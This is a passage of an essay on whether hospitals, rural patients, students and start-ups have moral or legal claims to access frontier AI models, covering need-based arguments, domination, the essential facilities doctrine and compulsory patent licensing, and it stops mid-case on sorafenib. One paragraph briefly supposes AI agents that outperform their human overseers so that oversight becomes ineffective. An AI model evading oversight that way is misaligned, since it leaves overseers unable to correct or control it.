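Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give a moral version of the argument that doesn't depend on treaties. It starts from a short list of basic needs, such as food, shelter, health and education. Their wider case for sharing the benefits of technology rests partly on contribution.

1. People whose basic needs go unmet have a claim to help.
2. Sometimes a technology is the only way to meet such a need, as when a drug is the only way to stop an epidemic.
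3. In those cases the claim usually overrides the owner's right to exclusive control.
4. Even when other means exist, the technology may be the best feasible one, because aid money comes with conditions and reforming institutions can take decades.

The argument depends heavily on its fourth step, which departs from the old doctrine. Aquinas required that there be no other remedy, whereas Gabriel and Kasirzadeh require only that the alternatives be unlikely to arrive. Their example is the mobile phone, which has helped people in poor countries to earn a living, get health care and call for help, without the obstacles that other kinds of aid run into. Relaxing Aquinas's condition seems reasonable, since a clinic that a government might build in twenty years is not really a remedy for a child's fever today.

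They concede that AI may not yet be necessary for human rights in many standard uses, but they can imagine exceptions, such as predicting extreme weather. They expect this to change if AI becomes as pervasive as electricity. What people can claim also depends on when they live. Nobody in 1850 had a claim to antibiotics, and if AI makes much better schooling possible, the human right to education may expand.

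On one view, the claimant's own state owes the help, and if that state fails, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help, which could be a developer. On another, everyone owes it directly but may choose how to contribute. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think each party should do its fair share and sometimes make up for those who do nothing. A developer could reasonably reply that it didn't cause the hospital's poverty, but a passer-by can have a duty to save a drowning man he didn't push in.

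The argument is also limited, as they admit, because it gives people a claim only while a basic need goes unmet. Someone who already has adequate health care, food and schooling has no claim under it, however far ahead other people are.

### The forceps again

While the Chamberlens kept their forceps secret, a woman in obstructed labour met the old conditions about as fully as anyone could. She and her child were both at risk of death. Before forceps, doctors performed caesareans that were often fatal, or tried to break the mother's pubic bone. The family could have taught other surgeons for a fee. They would have lost a business advantage but kept their instruments and skill.

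In 1813, long after the design had become common knowledge, a visitor to the family's old house in Essex found three pairs of forceps under the floor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast the family with Volvo, where Nils Bohlin invented the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. Volvo let other manufacturers use the design for free, and the belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

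Forceps and seat belts are easy cases for a claim to access, because nobody can use them to attack a thousand people at once. People who needed forceps also had no substitute for generations, whereas published AI models catch up with frontier models after some months. The comparison works best for a safe model that meets a life-threatening need nothing else can meet, where a delay of months could cause many deaths.

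### Four cases

**The hospital.** Assume that Mythos would find flaws that the hospital's staff and usual tools would miss. The danger to patients is grave, but nobody has attacked yet, and Aquinas wrote about imminent danger. Grotius is more helpful here because he allows neighbours to pull the house down before the fire arrives, and a state to occupy neutral ground before the enemy does, if it acts on real grounds, not imaginary fears. A hospital with evidence that criminals are using comparable models against similar hospitals would meet that standard.

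The hospital must also have done what it can to protect itself. It can install overdue updates, keep copies of its records offline and use a published model to check its own software. These steps may not be enough if the attackers' tools are better than anything published. Even then, the hospital would not need its own account if the EU's cybersecurity agency, which reportedly got access to Mythos in June, examined its systems. So the hospital has a strong claim to protection, but a claim to use the less restricted version only if nobody who already has it will help.

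Whether Anthropic can spare the capacity depends on who is using it. If other hospitals in the same danger were using all its chips, Grotius's rule about equal need suggests that they could keep their access. But Anthropic also sells computing time to people who are polishing presentations, which can wait. A harder objection is that the hospital might leak what it receives, and whoever obtained it could use it to injure others. Aquinas did not have to consider this risk, because a stolen loaf does not endanger third parties.

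A woman lives a day's journey from the nearest doctor, and her son has a fever and a stiff neck. Her need is as serious as the hospital's, but she needs much less from AI. A free chatbot or a published model can tell her that these may be signs of meningitis and that she should leave for the doctor at once. The published model could run on a computer in the village school, if there is one, without an internet connection.

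The free models are enough for her question, but two billion people have no internet access, according to a figure Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. If she is one of them, she lacks a phone signal, a bus and antibiotics, and Mythos would supply none of them. Her claim is mainly against her own government, and then against richer states and firms that could help.

If the free models disappeared, she would have a claim on a developer, which could easily afford to answer her. At the list price of Mythos 5.2, a reply of 1,000 tokens costs four cents. But a billion such replies would cost $40 million, so the developer could fairly ask governments to share the cost. Aquinas likewise leaves owners some discretion in ordinary times because no one person can help everybody.

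A student who wants help with calculus but can't afford a subscription usually has no claim to the newest model. Education is a human right, but a claim based on need requires that no other means will serve, and in most courses she can learn the subject from her teacher, a library or a free model. She would have a better case if her university set assignments on the assumption that everyone used a frontier model. The university would then have created the need, and it should provide the model or change the assignments. If it provided the model only to students who could pay, it would be treating students unequally in something it had made part of their education.

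The start-up's founders want the less restricted version so that they can build a security product before a competitor does. If they fail, they will lose money and have to look for jobs, but that is not what Locke meant by extreme want. They can also build on the safeguarded version or on a published model, as many firms already do. They can't appeal to Grotius's right of harmless use either, since they would use computing capacity and might take some of the developer's customers. If a single developer controlled something that no firm could compete without, the founders might have a complaint about competition, but not about need.

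Of the four, only the hospital has a need that published models may be unable to meet, and even the hospital may not need its own account. This conclusion depends on published models remaining available. The hospital's claim would be stronger if developers stopped publishing them, or if attackers' tools became even more capable relative to them.

### When the gap itself is the complaint

Locke's paragraph on charity also says that a man may not withhold relief to make a starving man his vassal, any more than a stronger man may hold a dagger to a weaker one's throat and offer him death or slavery. Locke adds that land is not the only advantage someone could use to extract obedience. Someone with a full barn in a famine, or someone who can swim when another is drowning, could do the same.

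Modern philosophers in the republican tradition, above all Philip Pettit, have built a theory of freedom on this kind of worry. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind and nobody could stop him. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes Pettit's test as whether someone has an "uncontrolled capacity" for arbitrary interference, not whether they have actually interfered wrongfully.

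Unlike a claim of need, a claim to protection from domination depends on how far apart people are. Suppose two neighbouring countries each have an AI system of strength 10, and a few years later one has a system of strength 100 and the other a system of strength 30. The second country's system is three times as strong as before, and if its hospitals and schools are now well equipped, it has no claim of need left. But it may be much less safe, since its neighbour may now be able to read its secret messages or shut down its power grid at will. The ceiling on the human rights argument doesn't apply to this claim, because being at someone's mercy matters however comfortable people are.

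The UN committee raised a similar concern about science in general, warning that advising poor states to stick to applied research widens the gap in knowledge and power. The Consumer Choice Center grants that the first societies to get new weapons used them to dominate their neighbours, but replies that such technologies also brought great wealth. That wealth doesn't answer a complaint about domination, even if the neighbours' descendants eventually shared in it.

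*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which whoever controlled an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, could override any existing political or military authority. It quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks that a few individuals holding such power would contradict the principle of democracy. This case is a forecast, but smaller gaps in AI capability already give some power to those who are ahead. A company that can find the flaws in all its rivals' software, while none of them can find the flaws in its own, has power over them even if it reports every flaw it finds.

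Ordinary access does little to remove this kind of power. Anthropic or the US government can take Fable away from a clinic that runs its appointments on it, as the June shutdown and the October rules for approved users showed. The more useful the model is, the more the clinic depends on their goodwill. The clinic could escape this dependence by holding its own copy of a model's weights, or by having a contract that the supplier can't end without notice, reasons and a hearing.

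### Spreading the power or controlling it

Giving more people strong AI systems is the obvious remedy for domination, but some of those people will want to dominate others. A government that receives the weights of a frontier model may become less vulnerable to Washington but much more dangerous to its own dissidents, who have no model or data centre. Giving access to governments and large firms can narrow the gap in power among them while widening the gap between them and everyone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

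Equal access to weights wouldn't produce equal power. An organisation with 100,000 chips can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model as one with 100 chips, so publishing the weights mostly helps those who already have the computing power to use them. Small users do get a model they can run without anyone's permission, which protects them from being cut off but not from a far bigger user.

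The other remedy is to leave the strong systems where they are and control the people who hold them. Courts, legislatures, inspectors and elections control armies in this way, and most citizens are content without armies of their own. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas of liberty to AI, recommends giving users more control over the algorithms they deal with, but places higher priority on building political institutions that hold developers accountable. In Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, the Pope calls for "disarming" AI, by which he partly means that technical power must not become a right to rule.

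*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes a right along these lines. It is mainly a right to a say in what developers build, with which data and at what risk, rather than a right to use AI. People would exercise it through such means as local AI councils and public audits. On the paper's four-step scale, people who can only buy and use AI services are on the lowest step, as the hospital would be if it had a Mythos account but no say in these decisions.

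Oversight of the powerful works only if the overseers are capable enough to exercise it. Central banks can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and occasionally do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that a formal power to overrule is not enough if those who hold it can't use it. When the gap in ability is itself the source of domination, reforming the institutions no longer helps. The paper is about AI agents that outperform their human overseers, but the point also applies to a company that uses such agents to outwit its regulator.

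For that reason the two remedies are not complete alternatives. A regulator that can't examine a model, or a court that has to take the developer's word for what it does, controls very little. So the argument from domination most strongly supports access for regulators, independent evaluators and others who check the powerful on everyone's behalf, and supports access for the start-up much less.

The argument from domination also helps foreigners more than citizens. American voters can, at least in principle, replace the officials who decide what Anthropic may sell and to whom, but Germans can't. *Digital Domination* observes that multinational technology companies are hard to hold accountable within a system of nation states. The German government has some power over what Anthropic does in Germany and almost none over an order from Washington. Until an international body or treaty can restrain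 such orders, Germany has a better case than any American state for wanting models that nobody else can switch off. A published model some months behind the frontier would meet part of that demand without requiring Anthropic to hand over the weights of Mythos.

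## The essential facilities doctrine

The start-up's founders wanted the less restricted model to beat a competitor, which gave them no claim of need, but they might still have a complaint about competition. Suppose they sell a service that searches other companies' software for flaws, the service works well only with Mythos, and Anthropic refuses to supply them because it plans to sell a similar service itself. Competition law usually allows a firm to refuse to supply a customer or rival, which is known as a refusal to deal. Under the essential facilities doctrine, however, a monopolist may have to share something that its rivals need in order to compete and cannot reasonably duplicate.

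### The duty to serve all comers

The common-law duty of innkeepers and carriers to serve the public is centuries older than the essential facilities doctrine. The duty protected customers rather than competitors. Lawyers have explained it in different ways, which have different consequences for AI developers.

One explanation for innkeepers' duty to take in travellers is that an innkeeper had a small monopoly over them at nightfall, but the duty also bound innkeepers with competitors across the street. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought that an innkeeper who hung out a sign had in effect promised to take in everybody who travelled that way, although few innkeepers can have seen it as a promise. The duty may also have grown out of a rule that made innkeepers pay for whatever their guests lost.

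If the duty to serve came from monopoly, a developer with several competitors owes nobody service. On Blackstone's account, a developer that advertises a model as open to the public must serve anyone who pays and behaves. That would cover Fable, which Anthropic offers to everybody, but not Mythos Preview, which it never advertised as open to the public.

American lawyers still disagree about how many businesses had this duty. *Public Accommodations Parlance* sets out the familiar account, in which owners have a clear right to exclude and the duty to serve is an exception for businesses that open their doors to the public. Some law professors, including Joseph Singer of Harvard, think every business open to the public once had to serve all comers, and that after Reconstruction segregationists invented the right to turn customers away. Public Discourse (2022) disputes that history. If Singer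 is right, a developer that sells to the public, however many competitors it has, needs a reason to refuse the German hospital an ordinary account.

Even a broad duty to serve has limits. An innkeeper owed a bed only to genuine travellers, and an electricity company may refuse a customer who wants the power for a crime. A developer could therefore have a duty to serve the public and still check who its customers are.

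### The American cases

US antitrust (competition) law generally leaves firms free to choose their customers, but its main statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids them to monopolise a market. Judges developed the essential facilities doctrine from cases in which a firm seemed to be monopolising a market by refusing to do business with others.

The first case, *Terminal Railroad* (1912), concerned a group of railways that jointly controlled the facilities for crossing the Mississippi at St. Louis. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly*, the Supreme Court let the group stay together on the condition that it either admit other railways or charge them fees that put them on nearly the same footing as its members.

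*Otter Tail* (1973) involved a single company that sold electricity to towns in its area. When some of the towns wanted to run their own supply, Otter Tail refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry power they had bought elsewhere. It argued that it had to keep its lines free for its own customers. The Supreme Court found no engineering obstacle and concluded that Otter Tail's only reason for refusing was to protect its monopoly.

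A federal appeals court in Chicago gave the doctrine its best-known form in the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983). MCI carried long-distance calls between cities through microwave towers. To reach its customers' telephones it had to connect the towers to local lines, which AT&T controlled, and AT&T refused the connections that MCI needed for two of its services. The court listed four things that a rival in MCI's position must prove:

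1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. The competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI proved all four elements. Duplicating AT&T's local network would have taken millions of miles of cable, and no regulator would have authorised such waste. AT&T had no good technical or business reason to refuse the connections.

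AT&T also argued that its refusal served the public interest. The court accepted that a carrier would not be liable if it refused in good faith and had a reasonable basis in regulatory policy for doing so. But the jury had seen internal documents that recommended "buying time" through "delaying tactics", and it was entitled to conclude that AT&T had acted in bad faith. A dominant developer that refused its rivals access on safety grounds could expect a court to examine its motives in the same way.

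The Supreme Court has never adopted the doctrine, though it has sometimes punished refusals to deal with competitors on other grounds. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, cancelled a joint ticket that it had offered for years with the owner of the fourth. The smaller company then in effect offered to buy its rival's tickets at full price, but the larger one refused. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because giving up profitable sales suggested that it wanted to harm its competitor.

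The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) describes *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. A 1996 statute required Verizon to share its telephone network with rivals, and a law firm that bought its service from one of them complained that Verizon had filled the rivals' orders badly. The Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act. It worried that forced sharing would discourage both monopolists and their rivals from investing, that judges would have to set prices and terms, and that competitors who had to negotiate with each other might collude. It neither recognised nor repudiated the essential facilities doctrine, but said the doctrine would have served no purpose here because the statute already gave the rivals access.

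The Court also distinguished Verizon from the earlier defendants. The Aspen company already sold lift tickets to the public, and Otter Tail already carried power for some customers, but Verizon had never sold the network elements its rivals wanted. By this reasoning, an order to sell Mythos's answers to one more security firm would be fairly close to *Aspen Skiing*, because Anthropic already sells them to approved firms. An order to hand over the weights, which Anthropic has never sold, would be much further from it.

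*Competition and Monopoly*, which the U.S. Department of Justice withdrew in May 2009, went further than the Court and concluded that liability for simply refusing to deal with a rival should have no meaningful role. The American legal scholar Erik Hovenkamp thinks the lower courts have nearly reached that point. He writes in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) that most of them have responded to *Trinko* by demanding proof that plaintiffs can almost never provide.

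### The European cases

European competition law forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. In *Magill* (1995), television companies used copyright in their programme listings to stop a publisher from producing a weekly guide to all the channels. The EU's highest court held that the refusal was an abuse. *Bronner* (1998) concerned a small Austrian newspaper publisher that wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The court ruled against it because newspapers could also reach readers through the post and shops. The publisher would have had to show that a second network was not viable even for a newspaper as big as its rival, not just that its own circulation was too small to pay for one.

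*IMS Health* (2004) applied similar conditions to a map dividing Germany into sales areas, which drug companies used to analyse their sales. Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, sums up the test that emerged from these three cases. The input must be indispensable for competing, the refusal must be likely to eliminate competition, and the owner must have no objective justification. If intellectual property protects the input, the refusal must also prevent a new product. He thinks the conditions became considerably looser after *Microsoft* (2007), in which the company had to give competitors the information their server software needed to work with Windows.

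The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) loosened the doctrine's requirements again. The energy company Enel had an app, JuicePass, that let drivers find and reserve charging stations for electric cars. In 2018 it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's built-in screen. Google refused, saying at first that only media and messaging apps were compatible because it had no template for other kinds, and later citing security and the resources a new template would take. The Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. According to Conventus Law, the authority reasoned that the app's success depended on being available on Android Auto, and a regional court rejected Google's appeal.

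Google might have won under *Bronner*, which requires that access be indispensable. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that Enel had continued to do well without Android Auto, and that access would only have made its app more attractive. But the EU court held that access need not be indispensable if a dominant firm developed its platform for other firms to use and not solely for its own business. Refusing access can then be an abuse if it hinders competition. The court thought that neither the owner's property right nor its incentive to invest justifies the stricter condition once it has opened its platform in this way.

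The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a firm with no template for a given kind of app may refuse access if providing one would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible for other reasons. Otherwise the firm must develop a template within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate price for it.

The court was concerned with danger to the platform, whereas a dangerous user of Mythos would mostly harm other people. That seems at least as good a reason to refuse access. But a dominant developer that gave this reason would probably have to show that it could not provide safe access, for example by checking its customers and withdrawing access from those who misuse the model. Anthropic's tiers of vetted access are roughly comparable to a template for a car screen, since both provide access while limiting the danger.

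### Four questions about a frontier model

American courts usually presume monopoly power only when a company's market share is above 70%, and almost never find it below 50%, according to the antitrust lawyer John Taladay in Competition Policy International's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023). No developer is likely to have that much of the market for general-purpose models, because as of December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell frontier models, and other companies, such as Meta and xAI, sell models of their own. The start-up would argue for a narrower market, such as models that can find serious flaws in software. Anthropic may have dominated that market in April 2026, but by the summer OpenAI had a rival programme for vetted defenders.

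The start-up can't duplicate a frontier model. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports that Meta trained LLaMA-65B, released in 2023, on $25 million worth of chips. The most powerful computers already cost far more. The 26,000 chips in a Google supercomputer of that period would have cost about $1 billion at the launch price of $40,000 each.

American and European courts might treat this cost differently. A court in Chicago found a basketball arena essential because building another would have cost too much for the deal at stake. By that standard the start-up has a good argument, since nobody would spend billions on a model to sell one security tool. Under *Bronner* the start-up would have to show that even a company as large as Anthropic could not build a second model, but OpenAI and Google have already built their own.

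More importantly, the start-up can buy from someone else. If OpenAI will supply a comparable model, Anthropic's is useful but not essential. Models with published weights are a weaker substitute, since they run some months behind the frontier. That lag hardly matters to a firm that drafts contracts, but a firm whose customers face attackers with the newest tools can't wait six months.

Several kinds of applicant have been refused access, but the third element concerns competitors. The organisations that lobbied for Mythos Preview in April were mostly potential customers, as was the hospital. Anthropic cut off foreign users in June because of a government order, which American courts would treat much more leniently than a commercial decision. The vetted security firms come closer to meeting this element, since as of October they could not yet sell products built on the models. Most other rivals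 can use Fable, which is enough for most purposes, and as in *Trinko*, the doctrine does little for someone who already has access.

Whether a developer can feasibly supply a rival depends on whether the rival wants to use the model on the developer's chips or to have the weights. A developer whose chips are busy has a better excuse than Otter Tail had. American courts have accepted that the owner of a market building may turn applicants away if it lacks space. But if a developer refused the start-up for lack of computing power and took on a bank as a new customer in the same week, the shortage would not explain the refusal. The remedy in *Terminal Railroad* suggests that a fair rule in a shortage is for the rival to queue on the same terms as everyone else. Handing over the weights would use none of the developer's chips, but courts also consider whether sharing a facility is safe, and sharing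 weights often isn't.

On these facts, the start-up's case fails mainly because it has other suppliers. The shortage of computing power would limit how much a developer had to supply, but would seldom excuse refusing one applicant altogether.

### A model that only one firm has

For a few weeks in the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview may have had no equal at finding flaws. If so, a firm that could not get it had no adequate substitute, and the first two elements arguably held. But a lawsuit about a model with a three-month lead would end long after the model was obsolete. AT&T refused MCI's connections in the early 1970s, and the appeals court did not rule until 1983.

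The answer would change if the lead lasted. Suppose one company stayed two years ahead of everyone else, and only its model could defend a company's computers against current attacks. Any security firm it refused would be in MCI's position. A European court could order the company to supply the firm even under the strict *Bronner* test, and so could an American court that accepted the four elements. The firm would get the model's answers at a reasonable price, up to its fair share of the capacity, but would have no claim to the weights.

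A rival developer that wanted the model's answers to train its own model would find it harder to win. *Trinko* treats the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, as a reward that encourages people to take risks. A company that had to help its rivals catch up would have less reason to get ahead. This argument would be much weaker if the company led because a government had stopped others from releasing comparable models, since its lead would not be a reward for its investment. In that case, the government would be the right body to set the terms of access, and *Trinko* leaves such sharing to regulators where they exist.

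### Refusing rivals in the same trade or the next one

Hovenkamp thinks courts are wrong to judge all refusals to deal by one standard. He imagines a company that has launched expensive satellites and is the only firm selling fast internet access in rural areas. Some rivals want to use the satellites to sell internet access themselves. Others sell telephone calls over the internet, and the company blocks their services so that its subscribers have to use its own phone service.

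He calls the company's refusal to share the satellites with other internet providers a primary refusal, because it protects the company's original business. Forcing it to share would take away the profits that made the satellites worth building. Blocking the telephone services is a secondary refusal, which lets the company extend its monopoly into another market. An order to stop blocking them would still leave the company its monopoly over satellite internet.

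Hovenkamp would leave primary refusals alone unless some other body of law, such as patent law or regulation, showed that the owner should have to share. He would judge secondary refusals roughly as courts judge tying, in which a monopolist makes customers take one product to get another. The rival would have to show that the refusal had shut it out of a substantial part of the second market.

Hovenkamp's distinction between primary and secondary refusals suits AI well. The start-up wants to sell a security service, so if Anthropic dominated the supply of suitable models and sold a competing service, its refusal would be secondary. A developer that demanded the weights to sell the same model more cheaply would face a primary refusal. Under this distinction, a model's owner would keep most of the protection that the incentive argument for ownership supports, but could not decide who may compete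 in every trade that uses a model.

Applying the doctrine depends on distinguishing a company's main business from its other businesses. A developer might start by selling answers to programmers, add a tool that writes programs by itself, and later use what it learns from the tool to improve the model. The company could then argue that a rival tool competes with its main product. Courts would have to decide case by case, though most disputes would probably be easier than this one.

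### Bans on building competing models

The bans in developers' terms of use on training competing models differ from a plain refusal to sell, because the developer will supply customers as long as they do not compete. The U.S. Department of Justice treats conditional refusals separately and says that antitrust should look at the condition and its effects on competition. A firm that can lawfully refuse to sell to a rival may therefore break the law by selling on condition that the customer not become one.

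Anthropic has enforced a term of this kind against its closest competitor. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tools, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. This resembles *Aspen Skiing* in that Anthropic stopped selling a rival something it sold to the public. But OpenAI had strong models of its own, while the rival in that case had almost nothing to sell that skiers would accept instead of the joint ticket.

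The ban falls much harder on a small developer. Suppose a university spin-off wants to build a cheap model for translating medical records, and learning from a frontier model's answers would cut its costs by 90%. If every frontier developer has the same ban, the spin-off cannot avoid it by switching supplier. Together, the bans can keep newcomers out even if no single developer has a monopoly. The doctrine handles this case badly because its first element requires a single monopolist. *Terminal Railroad* involved a group, but its members had acted together, which companies that merely copy each other's terms have not done.

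There is also a respectable case for the ban, because a developer that had to let customers copy its model's abilities would in effect be sharing the source of its advantage. The ban is therefore mainly what Hovenkamp calls a primary refusal. This makes a ban on training a close copy easier to justify than a ban on building anything that competes with any of the developer's products. If a developer let the start-up use the model only if it stopped selling security tools, that condition would go far beyond protecting the investment in the model.

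### A strict standard or a public utility

Zapata Sevilla, writing before the Android Auto judgment, argues that courts should order access to general-purpose models only rarely. He points out that large technology companies are still competing for a new market and use AI to attack one another's older businesses, as Microsoft did when it put ChatGPT into its search engine to challenge Google. He thinks competition authorities underestimate the risks these companies take because they notice the products that succeed and forget failures such as Windows Phone. He also doubts that regulated access would be temporary, because telecommunications regulation was still expanding after more than twenty years of liberalisation.

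He concedes that indispensability is too strict a test for digital markets, where nothing legally or physically prevents a competitor from building an alternative. He would relax it and focus on why the owner refused. A refusal would be abusive only if objective evidence showed that its sole explainable purpose was to exclude all competition. Such evidence could include the owner giving up short-term profits to harm a competitor later.

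Very few refusals would fail that test. Anthropic could cite safety and scarce chips in almost every case, and a company that wanted both to protect the public and to cripple a competitor would have a purpose besides exclusion. The start-up would lose even if the refusal had badly damaged competition. Zapata Sevilla's worry about investment is a good reason to let owners keep their core business, but a weaker reason to excuse a secondary refusal.

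The opposing proposal is to regulate AI as a public utility, a business such as a railway or power company that the state lets grow large on condition that it serves everyone on fair terms. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Zapata Sevilla reports that Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek think the market for the most capable models is already one, because of economies of scale, the advantage of being first, and the scarcity of data, computing power and talent. They expect more competition among less capable models.

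The argument for treating frontier AI as an essential facility is strong for training and weaker for use. For example, if a model cost $2 billion to train and $10 a year per user to run, two competing firms that each trained their own model and split the users equally would together spend $4 billion on training, but no more on running the models than a single firm would.

| Users | Cost per user in the first year with one firm | With two firms |
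|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $30 | $50 |
| 1 billion | $12 | $14 |

If a model costs $2 billion to train and $10 per user to serve, a second firm that trains its own model raises the average cost per user from $30 to $50 when there are 100 million users. With a billion users, the average rises only from $12 to $14, and competition could easily save that much in other ways. But if training cost $20 billion, the average for a billion users would again be $30 with one firm and $50 with two. So whether frontier AI tends towards monopoly depends on whether training costs grow faster than the number of users. Several firms have stayed at the frontier so far, perhaps because investors are willing to pay for duplication in the hope of winning.

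*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues for intervening in AI markets even if no single firm dominates them. It finds that a few firms dominate the supply of advanced chips and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, on which most model makers depend. It says that lawsuits come too late and deal with one abuse at a time, and that rules made in advance would let more firms build on AI. One such rule would separate lines of business, as an American law of 1906 did when it barred railways from carrying goods they had a stake in. A company that rents out computing power could likewise be barred from competing with its customers. Another rule would require owners of models and clouds to serve everyone at equal, published prices. The state could also offer its own cloud computing.

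According to the article, published models probably won't remove the need for these rules, since users of those models still have to rent chips from the same few companies. Large firms can also absorb open projects, as Amazon did when it based its own database service on MongoDB, an open-source database.

Utility rules would help the hospital and the student more than the essential facilities doctrine would, because they protect customers as well as rivals. They also suit Fable better than Mythos. Requiring a developer to sell the less restricted version to everyone would defeat the purpose of vetting, unless the vetting criteria were public and the same for everyone. Price regulation looks premature because prices have been falling quickly. The case for equal access is strongest for chips and cloud computing, where a few suppliers can decide who gets to compete.

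### How much the doctrine says about morality

Even where the essential facilities doctrine applies, it doesn't show that a rival deserves access for its own sake. American antitrust law protects the competitive process for the benefit of consumers, and it protects particular competitors only as a means to that end. Suppose a town makes its only bus company share a depot with a second one because fares are too high. If fares then fell for some other reason, the town could end the arrangement without wronging the second company.

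The doctrine also excludes most of the people who want access to AI, including the hospital, the student and the woman whose son has a fever, because they don't compete with any developer. An application developer could win access to a model for a game, while a hospital that wanted the same model for a far better reason would have no case.

The essential facilities doctrine can reflect a real moral claim even though a rival's claim under it lapses once a substitute appears. A starving man's claim to a loaf also lapses once other food is available. Both claims are to the means of doing something rather than to a particular owner's property. Villagers who dug a well together have a different kind of claim, since they may draw water from it even if there is a river nearby.

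Taladay objects that the doctrine tampers with property rights for the sake of people who invested nothing in the property. Other critics admit that it marks a limit on property rights but think it defines that limit badly. The American antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice, called it an epithet for "some exception to the right to keep one's creations to oneself" and complained that it left the exceptions undefined.

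The cases support a limited conclusion about the right to exclude. Otter Tail kept its lines and the Aspen company kept its mountains, and each lost only the power to use them to shut out a competitor. A law can be unjust, so these judgments don't prove that the limit is morally right. But the limit fits the argument from domination, on which it matters that one party can decide whether others may carry on their trade. It also leaves the owner with the income that rewards its work and investment. The American evidence is thinner than the European, since the Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine and has become reluctant to find new exceptions.

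The European court's distinction between a platform built for its owner and one opened to others may be more useful morally than the four elements. It resembles Blackstone's idea about the innkeeper's sign. Someone who builds a private tool and never offers it to anyone has invited nobody to rely on it, so people who go without it have little complaint unless they need it badly. Once a company invites the public to build businesses and hospital systems on its model, it is fair to ask why the company turns a customer away. Danger and lack of capacity would be good answers, but a wish to keep the customer from competing in some other trade would not. Since the invitation went to everyone, the hospital can ask for a reason too, though competition law would not help it. It can ask about Fable, which Anthropic has offered to the public, but about Mythos only on the terms Anthropic has announced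 for approved users.

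## Compulsory licensing of patents

Competition law can't help the German hospital, because the hospital doesn't compete with anyone who makes AI. Patent law has a kind of forced sharing that might suit the hospital better. If a patent keeps patients from a medicine they need, a state can grant another company a compulsory licence, which lets it make the medicine without the patent owner's consent, in return for payment. Every EU member state has a law that provides for such licences.

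### The patent bargain

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application date. In return, the inventor has to publish how it works. *A one-time-only combination* (Weber and Mills, 2010) describes this as an exchange in which the state grants a monopoly and the public gets the invention and the knowledge of how to reproduce it.

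Suppose a chemist finds a cheaper way to make blue dye. If she keeps the method secret, her advantage lasts only until a competitor works it out, which might take one year or fifty. If she patents it, she can stop her competitors from using it for 20 years, but they can read how it works long before the patent expires and may think of something better.

The public gets a poor return if the chemist then makes very little dye, charges a price that few can pay and refuses to license anyone else. A compulsory licence is a simple remedy. Because the method is already public, the chemist doesn't have to hand anything over. The state only has to stop enforcing her monopoly against one dye works and make sure it pays her.

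### The international rules

The Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty on patents and trade marks, lets states grant compulsory licences to prevent abuses of patents, such as failure to use the invention. A company seeking a licence on that ground must wait until three years after the patent was granted or four years after the patent application, whichever is later. The request fails if the owner shows a legitimate reason for not using the invention.

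The TRIPS Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took effect in 1995, requires members to grant patents in all fields of technology. Its Article 31 lets them license a patent without the owner's consent, on several conditions:

- **Individual merits.** The state has to judge each application separately.
- **Prior negotiation.** The applicant must first have asked the owner for a licence "on reasonable commercial terms and conditions", according to the text in IPPT's *Article 31*, and failed to get one within a reasonable time. A state may skip this step in an emergency, for public non-commercial use, or to correct anticompetitive behaviour.
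- **Limited scope.** The licence covers only the purpose for which the state granted it, and is open to termination once the reasons for it have gone and are unlikely to return. The owner can still sell the invention and license it to others.
- **Payment.** The owner gets adequate remuneration, which depends on the economic value of the licence.
- **Review.** A court or another independent authority must be able to review both the licence and the payment.
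- **Domestic supply.** The licensee must produce mainly for the country that granted the licence.

A state doesn't need an emergency to grant a compulsory licence. The WTO's Doha Declaration of 2001 confirmed that each member may choose its own grounds.

The condition on domestic supply hurt the poorest countries. A country with no drug factories could grant a licence but had no manufacturer to use it, and a country with factories couldn't license them to produce mainly for export. WTO members waived the condition for medicines in 2003, and the waiver became a permanent part of the agreement in 2017, as Article 31bis.

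### Sorafenib in India

In March 2008 the drug company Bayer obtained an Indian patent on sorafenib, which relieves pain and slows the spread of advanced kidney and liver cancer. Bayer charged Rs 280,428 (about $5,600) for a month's treatment. In December 2010 the Indian manufacturer Natco asked Bayer for a licence to make the drug and sell it for less than Rs 10,000 a month. Bayer refused within three weeks. Natco applied for a compulsory licence in July 2011, and the Controller of Patents granted it in March 2012.

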